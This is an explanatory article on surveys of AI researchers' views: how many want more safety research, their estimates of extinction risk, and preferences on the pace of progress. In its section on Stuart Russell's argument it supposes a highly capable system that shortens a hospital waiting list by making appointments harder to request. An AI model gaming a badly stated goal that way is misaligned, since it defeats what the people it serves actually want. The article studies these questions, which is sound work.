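# How AI researchers divide over risk, and how many put safety before capability

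## What it means to prioritise safety, and who counts as an AI researcher

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous their technology is and how much of the field's effort should go into making it safe. The dangers they discuss range from harms that already occur, such as faked videos and hiring software that discriminates, to a loss of human control over machines more capable than people. The most extreme is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Over the past decade, several groups have surveyed researchers to try to measure their views. Others have counted the people, papers and money that go to safety work.

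Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report that 70% of the researchers who answered their question in 2023 wanted safety research to have more priority. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found that only about 3% of theirs named existential risk as the thing that worried them most about AI. Both figures could be true of the same people, even though they seem to conflict, because they measure different opinions. The two teams also calculated their percentages out of different groups.

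### Five numerators

Someone who asks how many AI researchers prioritise safety could have any of these quantities in mind:

- researchers who want more safety research than there is now, which is their stated priority;
- researchers who assign a high probability to an AI catastrophe (the informal name for that probability is "P(doom)");
- researchers who name such a catastrophe as their main worry;
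- researchers who themselves work on safety;
- the share of the field's papers, money or computing power that goes to safety.

Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise safety research compared with how much it does now. A respondent who would raise safety's share of the field from 1% to 2% therefore gives the same kind of answer as one who would raise it to half, and a respondent who cares a great deal about safety but thinks the balance is about right is not counted among those who want more. The question was about society's priorities, not about whether respondents put safety ahead of capability in their own work. Many who want more safety research may want more capability research too.

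Counting researchers with a high P(doom), their estimate of the probability of extinction, requires a cut-off, and the count changes depending on whether "high" means 1%, 10% or 50%. If a survey asks only for a researcher's main worry, a fear that ranks second usually goes unrecorded. Counting people who work on safety requires a rule for part-timers. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full-time work or the same amount spread over several people. Shares of money and computing power don't measure people's views, since a company whose whole staff favoured safety research could still use nearly all its computing power to build larger models.

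Petra, an invented researcher, works at a university on making image-recognition models train faster. She thinks safety deserves more attention than it gets. She puts the chance of an extinction-level catastrophe from AI at 10%, but she worries most about faked video at election time. One day a week she works with a doctoral student on making image models harder to fool, a project that uses about 2% of her lab's computing time.

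Petra counts as someone who wants more safety research. She counts as having a high P(doom) if the cut-off is 10%, but not if it is 20%. She does not count among people whose main worry is existential risk. She adds one to a headcount of safety researchers that includes part-timers whole, a fifth to one that converts them to full-time equivalents, and nothing to one that leaves them out. A field of a thousand researchers like her would, without contradiction, be 100% in favour of more safety research and 0% mainly worried about extinction, and would devote 20% of its working time and 2% of its computing power to safety.

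### Where safety research ends and capabilities research begins

AI safety research aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems, while capabilities research aims mainly to make them able to do more. Grace and colleagues gave their respondents nearly the same definition of safety research, but counted risk reduction only to the extent that it goes beyond what more capable systems would achieve anyway. For example, work that improves a driving system's vision is capabilities research, even if the system hits fewer pedestrians as a result.

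They added four examples: work on making models interpretable to people for the sake of safety, research on long-term existential risks, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), and policy research on how to maximise AI's public benefits. The last example need not concern catastrophe, so a respondent could want more "safety research" in this sense without fearing one.

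Capabilities researchers show what a system can do, and they mostly care about its average performance. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), safety researchers have to show what nobody can make the system do, even deliberately. If a model passes 99.9% of its tests, they care about the 0.1% it fails.

A definition by aim is hard to apply because a single technique can serve both aims. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and developers use those ratings as a reward signal to train the model to give the kind of answers people rated highly. Some of the researchers who developed the method saw it as a first step towards controlling more powerful systems. It makes models less likely to produce harmful answers, but it also makes them much better at following instructions,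 which is what customers pay for. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls such side effects "capabilities externalities" and gives the modelling of user preferences as an example.

Safety researchers themselves disagree about whether to count RLHF as safety or capability work, even when they agree on what the technique does. Critics say that it removed an obstacle to selling chatbots and so drew a great deal of money into building stronger models. Its defenders reply that somebody would have developed it sooner or later, and that nobody could properly study the harder problems of control before a basic solution existed.

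In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to settle such cases by measurement. The title is their word for passing off gains in capability as progress on safety. They collected 26 chat models' scores on a dozen benchmarks (standard tests) of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into one capability score per model. This score was the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across the models, and it captured about 71% of the variation. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability, where 100% means identical rankings and 0% means no relation.

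Two benchmarks of how well a model satisfies human preferences correlated with capability at 79% and 62%. Capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so a test of whether people like a model's answers is, for practical purposes, another capability test. Three common benchmarks of social bias fell between −37% and 33%, which Ren and colleagues treat as low, although two other bias tests exceeded 75%. By this standard, much work on bias is more clearly distinct from capabilities research than training on human preferences is. These results cover only models from 2024 and earlier, and a property that improves with capability may still matter for safety. But they do show that classifying research by researchers' aims can give different totals from classifying it by measured effects.

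A researcher who checks hiring software for racial discrimination is plainly trying to reduce harm, but it is an open question whether this kind of harm falls under AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI systems. They think many people in the field would agree with this if asked, yet speak and act on a narrower idea centred on catastrophic risks from future systems, which leaves bias, misinformation and privacy at the margin or outside. They add that where the boundary is drawn influences who works with whom, which research trends the field takes seriously and which experts politicians hear from.

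The narrower usage reflects the safety field's history. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to writing on existential risk by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and to the later influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Research on AI ethics grew out of a different tradition. But the published literature on AI safety is broader than that origin suggests. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that they address many kinds of risk across the whole life of an AI system. They take this as a reason to treat AI safety as part of technological safety in general.

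A narrow count is still useful, because someone who wants to know how many people are working to prevent extinction learns little from a total that includes audits of hiring software. It is probably sensible to check which harms any figure covers. The range of harms seems to matter little for surveys of opinion, since the answers barely changed when Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents in 2023 an extra example about reducing bias. But it can greatly change counts of people, papers and money.

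### Whom to divide by

AI researchers are not licensed, and no register of them exists, so anyone who wants to know what percentage prioritise safety must first compile a list of researchers. The two main surveys compiled theirs in different ways.

AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, runs the AI Impacts survey, formally the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the organisation's *FAQ* on its methods. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues listed everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, about 21,800 people. They wrote to those whose email addresses they could find, offered them $50 each and received 2,778 responses that October. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, philanthropic funders that also support work on AI risk, paid for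 the round.

The UCL survey comes from the Department of Science and Technology Studies at University College London. O'Donovan and colleagues started from arXiv, an online repository where researchers post papers, often before or without formal publication. They found 165,226 people who had written papers in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, and invited a random sample of 99,516. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and respondents were not paid. The analysis covers 4,260 respondents. British public research funders, including Responsible AI UK and two research councils, supported the work.

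O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk, and they object to treating researchers as if they had a special ability to predict. They present their own 3% figure as a corrective to the safety field's interest in long-term and speculative dangers. The two teams' points of view don't make either set of answers wrong, but they help to explain why AI Impacts asked for probabilities while O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question about worries.

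The UCL list is more than seven times as long as the AI Impacts list and has a different mix of people, including scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study the technology. A researcher who had a paper at one of the five conferences in 2022 and also posted it on arXiv would be on both lists. A biologist who used a neural network to classify cells and posted the paper in arXiv's machine-learning category would be only on the UCL list. Someone who trains large models at a company but has published nothing since 2019 would be on neither.

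That last absence matters most to anyone who wants to know what the builders of the strongest systems think, because neither survey is a poll of frontier companies (the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable models). Both lists depend on publication, and much work at these companies stays unpublished. Company researchers who were invited may also have been less inclined to reply. When Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. In the UCL survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

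Open letters show how many people signed, but not what share of AI researchers agree, because nobody knows how many researchers read the letter and declined to sign, or how many never saw it. Signatories also often include people from outside the field.

The two surveys also differ in the machines and disasters they cover. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, but researchers disagree about the term, and O'Donovan and colleagues used it in a question without defining it. Grace and colleagues asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider whether such machines were feasible, not whether anyone would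 adopt them. A system could count as AGI under most definitions but fall well short of HLMI.

Grace and colleagues asked directly about existential risk, in the words "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The UCL question named no danger. O’Donovan and colleagues sorted the written answers afterwards, with one category for existential risk and separate ones for "alignment and control" and "disempowerment". Their example of the last category is a respondent who wrote of the eventual disempowerment of humans as AI systems grow more capable, although Grace and colleagues' wording would also cover that fear.

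## Asking whether safety research should get more priority

In one multiple-choice question in the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much priority safety research should have compared with now. Of the 1,329 people who answered in 2023, 70% chose "more" or "much more". The other options were "about the same", "less" and "much less".

Those 1,329 are just under half of the people who took the survey, because Grace and colleagues showed most questions to a random fraction of respondents so that nobody had to answer all of them. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The 1,329 are therefore a fair sample of those who took part, but this does not show how well the participants represent the field.

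### The test with an extra example

The four standard examples of safety research are so varied that answers might depend on which ones people see. Grace and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving half the respondents the extra example about bias. If many researchers cared about discrimination but thought "safety" meant science-fiction scenarios, the extra example should have moved their answers towards "more".

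It made no detectable difference. The average answers of the two halves were 0.03 standard deviations apart, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about 56% of such experiments (p = .564). With about 660 people in each half, any true effect is probably small and unlikely to be much more than 0.14 standard deviations.

Respondents may already have thought of work on bias as safety research, or those who wanted more may have wanted more of everything on the list. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show what researchers would say about extinction research alone, because both halves saw the same four broad examples rather than a list limited to catastrophic risks.

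### From 49% to 70%

In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted safety research to get more priority. The share rose to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. AI Impacts kept the question's wording nearly the same, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the wording is unlikely to account for the rise.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports on a separate survey of a similar population, which 524 researchers answered in September and October 2019, between the first two of those rounds. Most had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and some had taken part in the AI Impacts survey of 2016. Of the respondents, 68% wanted AI safety, "broadly defined", to have more priority.

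| Year | Survey | Respondents | Wanted more priority | Sampling margin (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 167 | 49% | ±8 points |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | up to 524 | 68% | ±4 points |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 263 | 68% | ±6 points |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 1,329 | 70% | ±2 points |

The margins of error cover only random sampling error among people willing to answer. The 19-point rise after 2016 is too large to put down to chance, but the two-point difference between 2022 and 2023 could easily be noise. If the 2019 question was similar enough to the others to compare, nearly all of the rise had happened by autumn 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

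Respondents' answers on safety research hardly changed between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, despite the public debate about AI in between. The 2022 round closed in early August, before the launch of ChatGPT, and the 2023 round opened after the launch and two well-publicised open letters on AI risk. Over those fourteen months, respondents brought forward their forecast for HLMI, machines that beat human workers at every task, by thirteen years. The survey's expansion from two publication venues to six did not hide a change in the safety answers, since the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held very similar opinions to the full group.

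AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results, which it describes as "coming soon" in its account of its methods. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for more recent surveys, and Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review from April 2026, includes no AI Impacts survey newer than the 2023 one. So the latest published answer to the priority question is more than three years old.

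### More than what?

A respondent picks "more" when the share of the field's effort she wants safety to get is larger than the share she believes it already gets. A researcher who wants 5% and thinks safety gets 1% today answers "more". If its share later rises to 5%, she answers "about the same", although she has not changed her mind about how much it should get. A colleague whose ideal is 30% answers "more" both times.

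The moving baseline complicates the comparison over time. If safety research grew between 2016 and 2023 and respondents noticed, some people whose wishes had been met would have left the "more" group, so a rising percentage would understate the increase in researchers' ideal share. But if respondents did not notice the growth, their answers may have reflected an outdated impression of neglect. Grace and colleagues gave no figure for the current level, and respondents had no agreed one to consult. Two people with identical wishes could give different answers because one guessed that safety gets a tenth of the field's effort and the other guessed a hundredth.

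A survey could avoid much of this by asking for an amount, such as how many of the next 100 research posts in AI should go to safety. An average of 3 would mean something very different from an average of 40, and readers could compare the answers between years. Grace and colleagues report no question of this kind. The difference between "more" and "much more" gives a rough idea of intensity, but one person might use "much more" to mean a doubling and another a fiftyfold increase.

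Respondents also did not have to say whether the money for extra safety research should come from capabilities research, other sciences or taxpayers. Many of the 70% may reasonably think that no choice is necessary, because safety research can expand in a fast-growing field without any capabilities researcher losing a job. If so, their answer is not evidence that they would accept slower progress in exchange for more safety.

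In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues listed 13 problems, from hiring bias to cyber attacks, and asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage them carefully over the next ten years. Each respondent rated five problems, drawn at random, on a scale from 0 (not at all important) to 3 (very important). Almost every problem averaged about 2.5. The one clear exception was reducing the risks of competition between the United States and China, at 1.8. Preventing failures of critical AI systems came in the top five, along with protecting privacy and preventing bias in criminal justice. People tend to call many things important when they don't have to choose between them, so it would be hard to set a budget from these ratings.

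In the same survey, Zhang and colleagues did ask about a proposal that would burden the respondents themselves: "pre-publication review", in which someone checks research for possible harm before its release. Such checks take time and may keep results secret, and 84% of respondents thought that researchers must always share at least a high-level description of their methods. Still, 59% supported review for work with some chance of an adverse impact. At least when surveyed, most respondents therefore seem to support caution even when it would modestly burden them.

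### An important problem, but not a more valuable one

Grace and colleagues came closer to asking respondents to choose between research topics when they asked about an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell worries that with highly advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For instance, if managers told a very capable system to shorten a hospital's waiting list, it might do so by making appointments harder to request. A more capable system could carry out a badly stated goal more thoroughly. Safety researchers use the term "alignment problem" for the task of making a system pursue what people actually want.

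Respondents read a summary of the argument and then judged how important the problem is. They also judged how hard it is, and how valuable it is to work on today, compared with other problems in AI. In 2023, 54% called it very important (41%) or among the most important problems in the field (13%). A similar majority thought it harder (36%) or much harder (21%) than other problems, but respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today.

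These answers can be consistent with each other. A researcher may think a problem is important but believe that useful work on it must wait until the systems in question exist, or that it is so hard that another year of effort would achieve little. She may also think her own field's problems are important. The 54% who called Russell's problem important did not have to rank it above anything else. The answers are also compatible with wanting more safety research. Someone who thinks alignment is as valuable as other topics but gets much less attention has a good reason to want its share raised.

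The answers weaken the idea that most researchers regard alignment as the field's most urgent task. A large majority said safety research should get more priority, but respondents did not generally favour alignment when they compared it with other work in AI. The comparison is limited, because alignment is only part of safety research as Grace and colleagues define it, and a respondent might put a higher value on interpretability or protection against misuse. Respondents in 2022 also rated the alignment problem as more important, more urgent and harder than those in 2016 had, and the 2023 answers followed the same pattern as 2022.

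Researchers can also favour safety work without sharing the public's fears. Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how far concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research. About 55% answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", and only 17% answered "not much" or "hardly at all". The question did not specify whose concerns or which risks, so some respondents might have been thinking of films about killer robots. Even so, the 70% is not an endorsement of every alarm non-experts have raised.

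### How fast AI should advance

A preference about speed has a cost that a preference for more research lacks, because slower progress delays benefits as well as dangers. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". They got these answers:

- much slower: 5%
- somewhat slower: 30%
- current speed: 27%
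- somewhat faster: 23%
- much faster: 16%

Slightly more people wanted faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%), and four in five chose the current speed or something close to it.

Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes a common objection to slowing down, that less cautious companies would overtake cautious ones. Even so, only about a third preferred a slower pace. But the instruction also makes the question hypothetical, and someone who feels optimistic about a pace may not support a law to bring it about.

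Respondents were randomly assigned to questions, so these answers can be compared with those on safety research. At most 35% of respondents wanted slower progress, and 70% wanted more priority for safety. Even if everyone who favoured a slower pace also wanted more safety research, at least 35% of respondents must have wanted more safety research without wanting AI to slow down. That is at least half of those who wanted more safety research. By similar arithmetic, at least 9% of respondents wanted both more safety research and faster progress.

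The UCL survey covered a broader group in the summer of 2024. About four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, and 29% were in favour, according to Tech Brew (2025). These figures suggest more caution than the AI Impacts answers, but the proposition was also more extreme. A researcher who was content with the pace of 2024 could reject "as quickly as possible" without wanting anyone to slow down.

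### Risk and benefit against the pursuit of AGI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that runs one of the conferences on the AI Impacts list, gave researchers a more direct choice. AAAI (2025) presents the work of a 24-member panel on the future of AI research, with chapters on 17 topics. The panel also collected opinions from the wider community, and 475 AI researchers answered its survey, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). Reportedly, 77% of respondents put designing AI systems with an acceptable profile of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing AGI.

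This result seems stronger than the 70% because respondents had to put one aim before the other, but the wording favours one side. Few people would say they prefer an unacceptable profile of risks and benefits, and respondents decided for themselves what "acceptable" meant. The two aims also don't necessarily conflict, since a company can pursue AGI and believe it is keeping the risks acceptable.

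Researchers can also turn down the pursuit of AGI for reasons unconnected with danger. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that many of the panel's respondents doubted that the methods of the time would lead there at all. Someone who thinks AGI is a distant or confused goal will naturally prefer to build useful systems now, and will be among the 77% whether or not she has ever worried about safety. In addition, 53% of the respondents came from North America and 67% from academia, so researchers at the companies that pursue AGI most directly can have had only a limited influence on the result.

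### The Cybernews poll of October 2026

In the most recent poll, the online cybersecurity publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers about the strongest AI systems between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had written or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including papers without peer review. According to Playtech's Romanian account of the poll, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% wanted to slow frontier development, 15.7% wanted to pause it temporarily and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace.

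The percentages correspond to 40, 16 and 26 people out of 102. Another 20 gave some other answer, and journalists covering the poll did not report how many of them wanted to go faster. They also added up the results differently. Playtech reported in its headline that almost 40% favoured slowing down, whereas Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same poll, reported that more than half favoured "slowing or stopping". Both are correct, although the pause respondents could choose was temporary.

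Support for slowing down may have risen from 35% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, but these two surveys are weak evidence of a rise. The 2026 poll had so few respondents that chance alone could put its figure anywhere from about 45% to 65%. Grace and colleagues asked about AI progress in general, while Cybernews asked only about the most advanced systems, and a researcher could easily want to slow those down and speed up everything else. "Current speed" also meant a different speed in 2026 than in 2023. The timing may have affected the 2026 result too. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* points out that the poll took place soon after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in public with a warning about human extinction.

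The other answers give some idea of why these researchers wanted to slow down. When asked for the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% chose the misuse of AI, for example in cyber attacks or to make biological weapons. Another 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power in a few companies, and 20.4% chose misaligned systems that pursue goals their designers did not intend. Almost half (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29.1% expected it to be bad.

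About 55% of respondents wanted to slow down or pause, but only about 20% saw misalignment as the greatest danger, so at least a third must have favoured a slower pace while seeing something else as the greatest danger. Some of them may still have counted misalignment as a lesser reason. About 64% thought it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and Alliancy reports that more than four in ten put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or higher.

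## Asking for the probability of catastrophe

Someone can want more safety research, or slower progress, without thinking a catastrophe is likely, so several groups have asked researchers to estimate its probability. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes one such poll from 2012 and 2013. It also mentions an earlier poll from the early 1970s, in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk was negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming".

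Müller and Bostrom surveyed people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, people who had attended conferences on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they wrote to, 170 replied. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, respondents gave existential catastrophe 18%.

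That average depended heavily on who was polled. People from the AGI conferences gave 24% and those from the philosophy conference 18%, while the Greek researchers gave 6% and the most cited authors 8%, less than half the overall average. The two more worried groups supplied 115 of the 170 replies, and both had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted.

Oren Etzioni, another AI researcher, published his own poll in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. The headline doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier poll, because "threat" has no agreed threshold. An expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 8% might or might not call AI a threat.

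### The long-run effect of HLMI

The AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues uses nearly the same five outcomes, with human extinction as the example of an "extremely bad" one. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. The survey's definition of HLMI sets a higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's, which covered only most professions. In 2023, 2,704 people answered.

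The median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. Some 58% of respondents gave at least 5%, 38% gave at least 10%, and about one in ten gave at least 25%.

Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That group makes up about a third of all respondents. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Overall, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Sorting researchers into optimists and "doomers" therefore misdescribes most of them, because they think advanced AI could turn out very well or very badly.

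Many established researchers also share the worry. Among respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, almost the same share as in the whole group. Among those with at least 20 years in their field, 48% did.

Answers to this question became somewhat less extreme between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean probability fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5%, as in 2016. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which offered the same five outcomes, the median was 2%. Answers to more direct questions about extinction hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, so the decline doesn't show that researchers grew calmer in the year of ChatGPT.

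### Three ways to ask about extinction

Grace and colleagues also gave most respondents one of three direct questions, chosen at random. Each asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general version asked about "future AI advances causing" this outcome. Another version named a mechanism, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the last repeated the general wording with a limit of 100 years. The results for 2023 were:

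| Version | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Grace and colleagues report that in 2022 the mean answer was 15.7% for the general version and 20.5% for the loss-of-control version, with the same medians as a year later. Only about 150 people answered each version in 2022, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed.

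The answers are somewhat inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet respondents gave it a higher mean probability, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred such surveys. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Naming a mechanism may make a disaster easier to imagine. The 100-year limit lowered the mean only slightly, perhaps because respondents expect most of the danger to come within a century or because they gave the limit little thought.

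The difference between these means and the 9% for "extremely bad" effects of HLMI is also puzzling, since the same people answered both kinds of question. The assumption that HLMI exists should have raised the 9%, if anything. Some respondents may have counted a severe loss of human power as merely "on balance bad". People may also give an outcome less probability when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they consider it alone. Either way, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys with different wording means little.

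Academics and industry researchers both had a median of 5% on the direct questions. The median was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia, against 5% among those who took it in North America and Europe. People who had thought a lot about the subject had a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more.

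### Why the mean is three times the median

The mean answer to the general version of the question was 16.2%, and the median was 5%. Both figures are correct, so journalists and campaigners can cite whichever suits them.

If nine researchers answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 80%, the median is the fifth answer, 5%. The mean is about 16%, and four of the nine answers are at least 10%. Removing the 80% answer halves the mean to about 8% but leaves the median at 5%.

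The real answers have a similar shape. Their median is 5%, so an answer can be at most 5 points below it but up to 95 points above it. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the general version and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. So at least one respondent in twenty said 70% or more, and those answers alone contribute at least 3.5 points to the mean of 16.2%.

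Kauk also asked 241 AI language models the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys like this one. Anyone who asks a chatbot what experts think may wrongly conclude that the experts agree.

"The median researcher says 5%" and "nearly half of researchers say at least 10%" can also describe the same answers. On the general version, at least half of the respondents gave 5% or less and 47% gave 10% or more, which leaves at most about 3% in between. People tend to use round numbers when they estimate small probabilities, and hardly anyone chose 6%, 7% or 8%. If about 40 of the 1,321 respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled. On the loss-of-control version, 51% gave at least 10%, so the median reached 10%.

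The median shows what a typical respondent thinks, but not how many respondents are very worried. The mean reflects both how many are very worried and how worried they are, though a small group can shift it a lot. Whether either is a good estimate of the risk itself depends on how one should average probabilities, which is a separate problem.

### Other groups and other catastrophes

Other surveys have produced figures from a few per cent to 80%, but their respondents were estimating different events with different deadlines:

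| Group | Event | Deadline | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-processing researchers, 2022 | AI decisions cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | This century | 36% agreed it was plausible |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| AI experts on a forecasting panel, mid-2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
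| Nordic researchers and experts, November 2026 | AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of human control | 2050 | Three at 60–80%; others low or with no estimate |

The language-processing researchers had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of how computers handle human language. Grace and colleagues report that 327 people took part, from a target population of 6,323, and that 64% disagreed with the statement. The 36% who agreed are a share of respondents, which is hard to turn into a probability of catastrophe. A researcher who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 2% might call it plausible because 2% is far from zero, or implausible because it is 98% likely not to happen. The statement also included disasters short of extinction, since an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but it covered only catastrophes caused by the decisions of AI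 systems. Someone mainly afraid of terrorists who use AI to design a virus could reasonably have disagreed.

The safety leaders were 59 people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for those who lead work on existential risk, and who agreed to share their answers publicly. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine gave 70% or more. The organisers did not mention AI in the question, so the estimates also cover nuclear war, engineered diseases and all other causes, although these respondents probably had AI mostly in mind. Some considered the two halves of the definition separately. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

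Their median is five times that of the AI Impacts respondents, which is unsurprising. People become safety leaders because they think the danger is serious, and the organisers invited them for that reason. Audiences select themselves in a similar way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to an event on the subject at Harvard University gave an average answer of 50.5% to a question worded almost the same as the general AI Impacts one. The answer format also differed a little, and AI had advanced between the two surveys, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference.

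The Nordic figures come from a questionnaire by the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet*, which 50 researchers and experts answered. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest estimates, 60–80%, came from three professors of mathematics at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg. These estimates are especially high given that the deadline was 2050, half a century earlier than in most of the other surveys. Other respondents thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak.

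A third group of Nordic respondents said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate. In a survey that accepts only numbers, people with this view must skip the question or give a figure they do not believe in, and the published average does not show that they think this. The three mathematicians, by contrast, would alone raise the average of 50 answers by about four points.

### The forecasting panel of 2026

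The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions) in waves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and produced the panel's latest risk estimates.

The institute asked for separate estimates in two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years:

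| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Much of the apparent disagreement about danger may therefore be disagreement about speed. Two experts could accept every number in the table and still give very different values of P(doom), because one expects the slow scenario and the other the rapid one. Someone who considered the two equally likely, and ruled out anything in between, would put P(doom) by 2100 at 6%.

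In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to meet the threshold of killing a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before that could happen.

The institute also asked about a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. In the rapid world, the median expert put the probability at 15% by 2100 and attributed about two-thirds of the danger to AI. In the slow world, AI's share was roughly 30%. So even experts who expect little from AI in the next few years tend to count it among the larger threats of the century.

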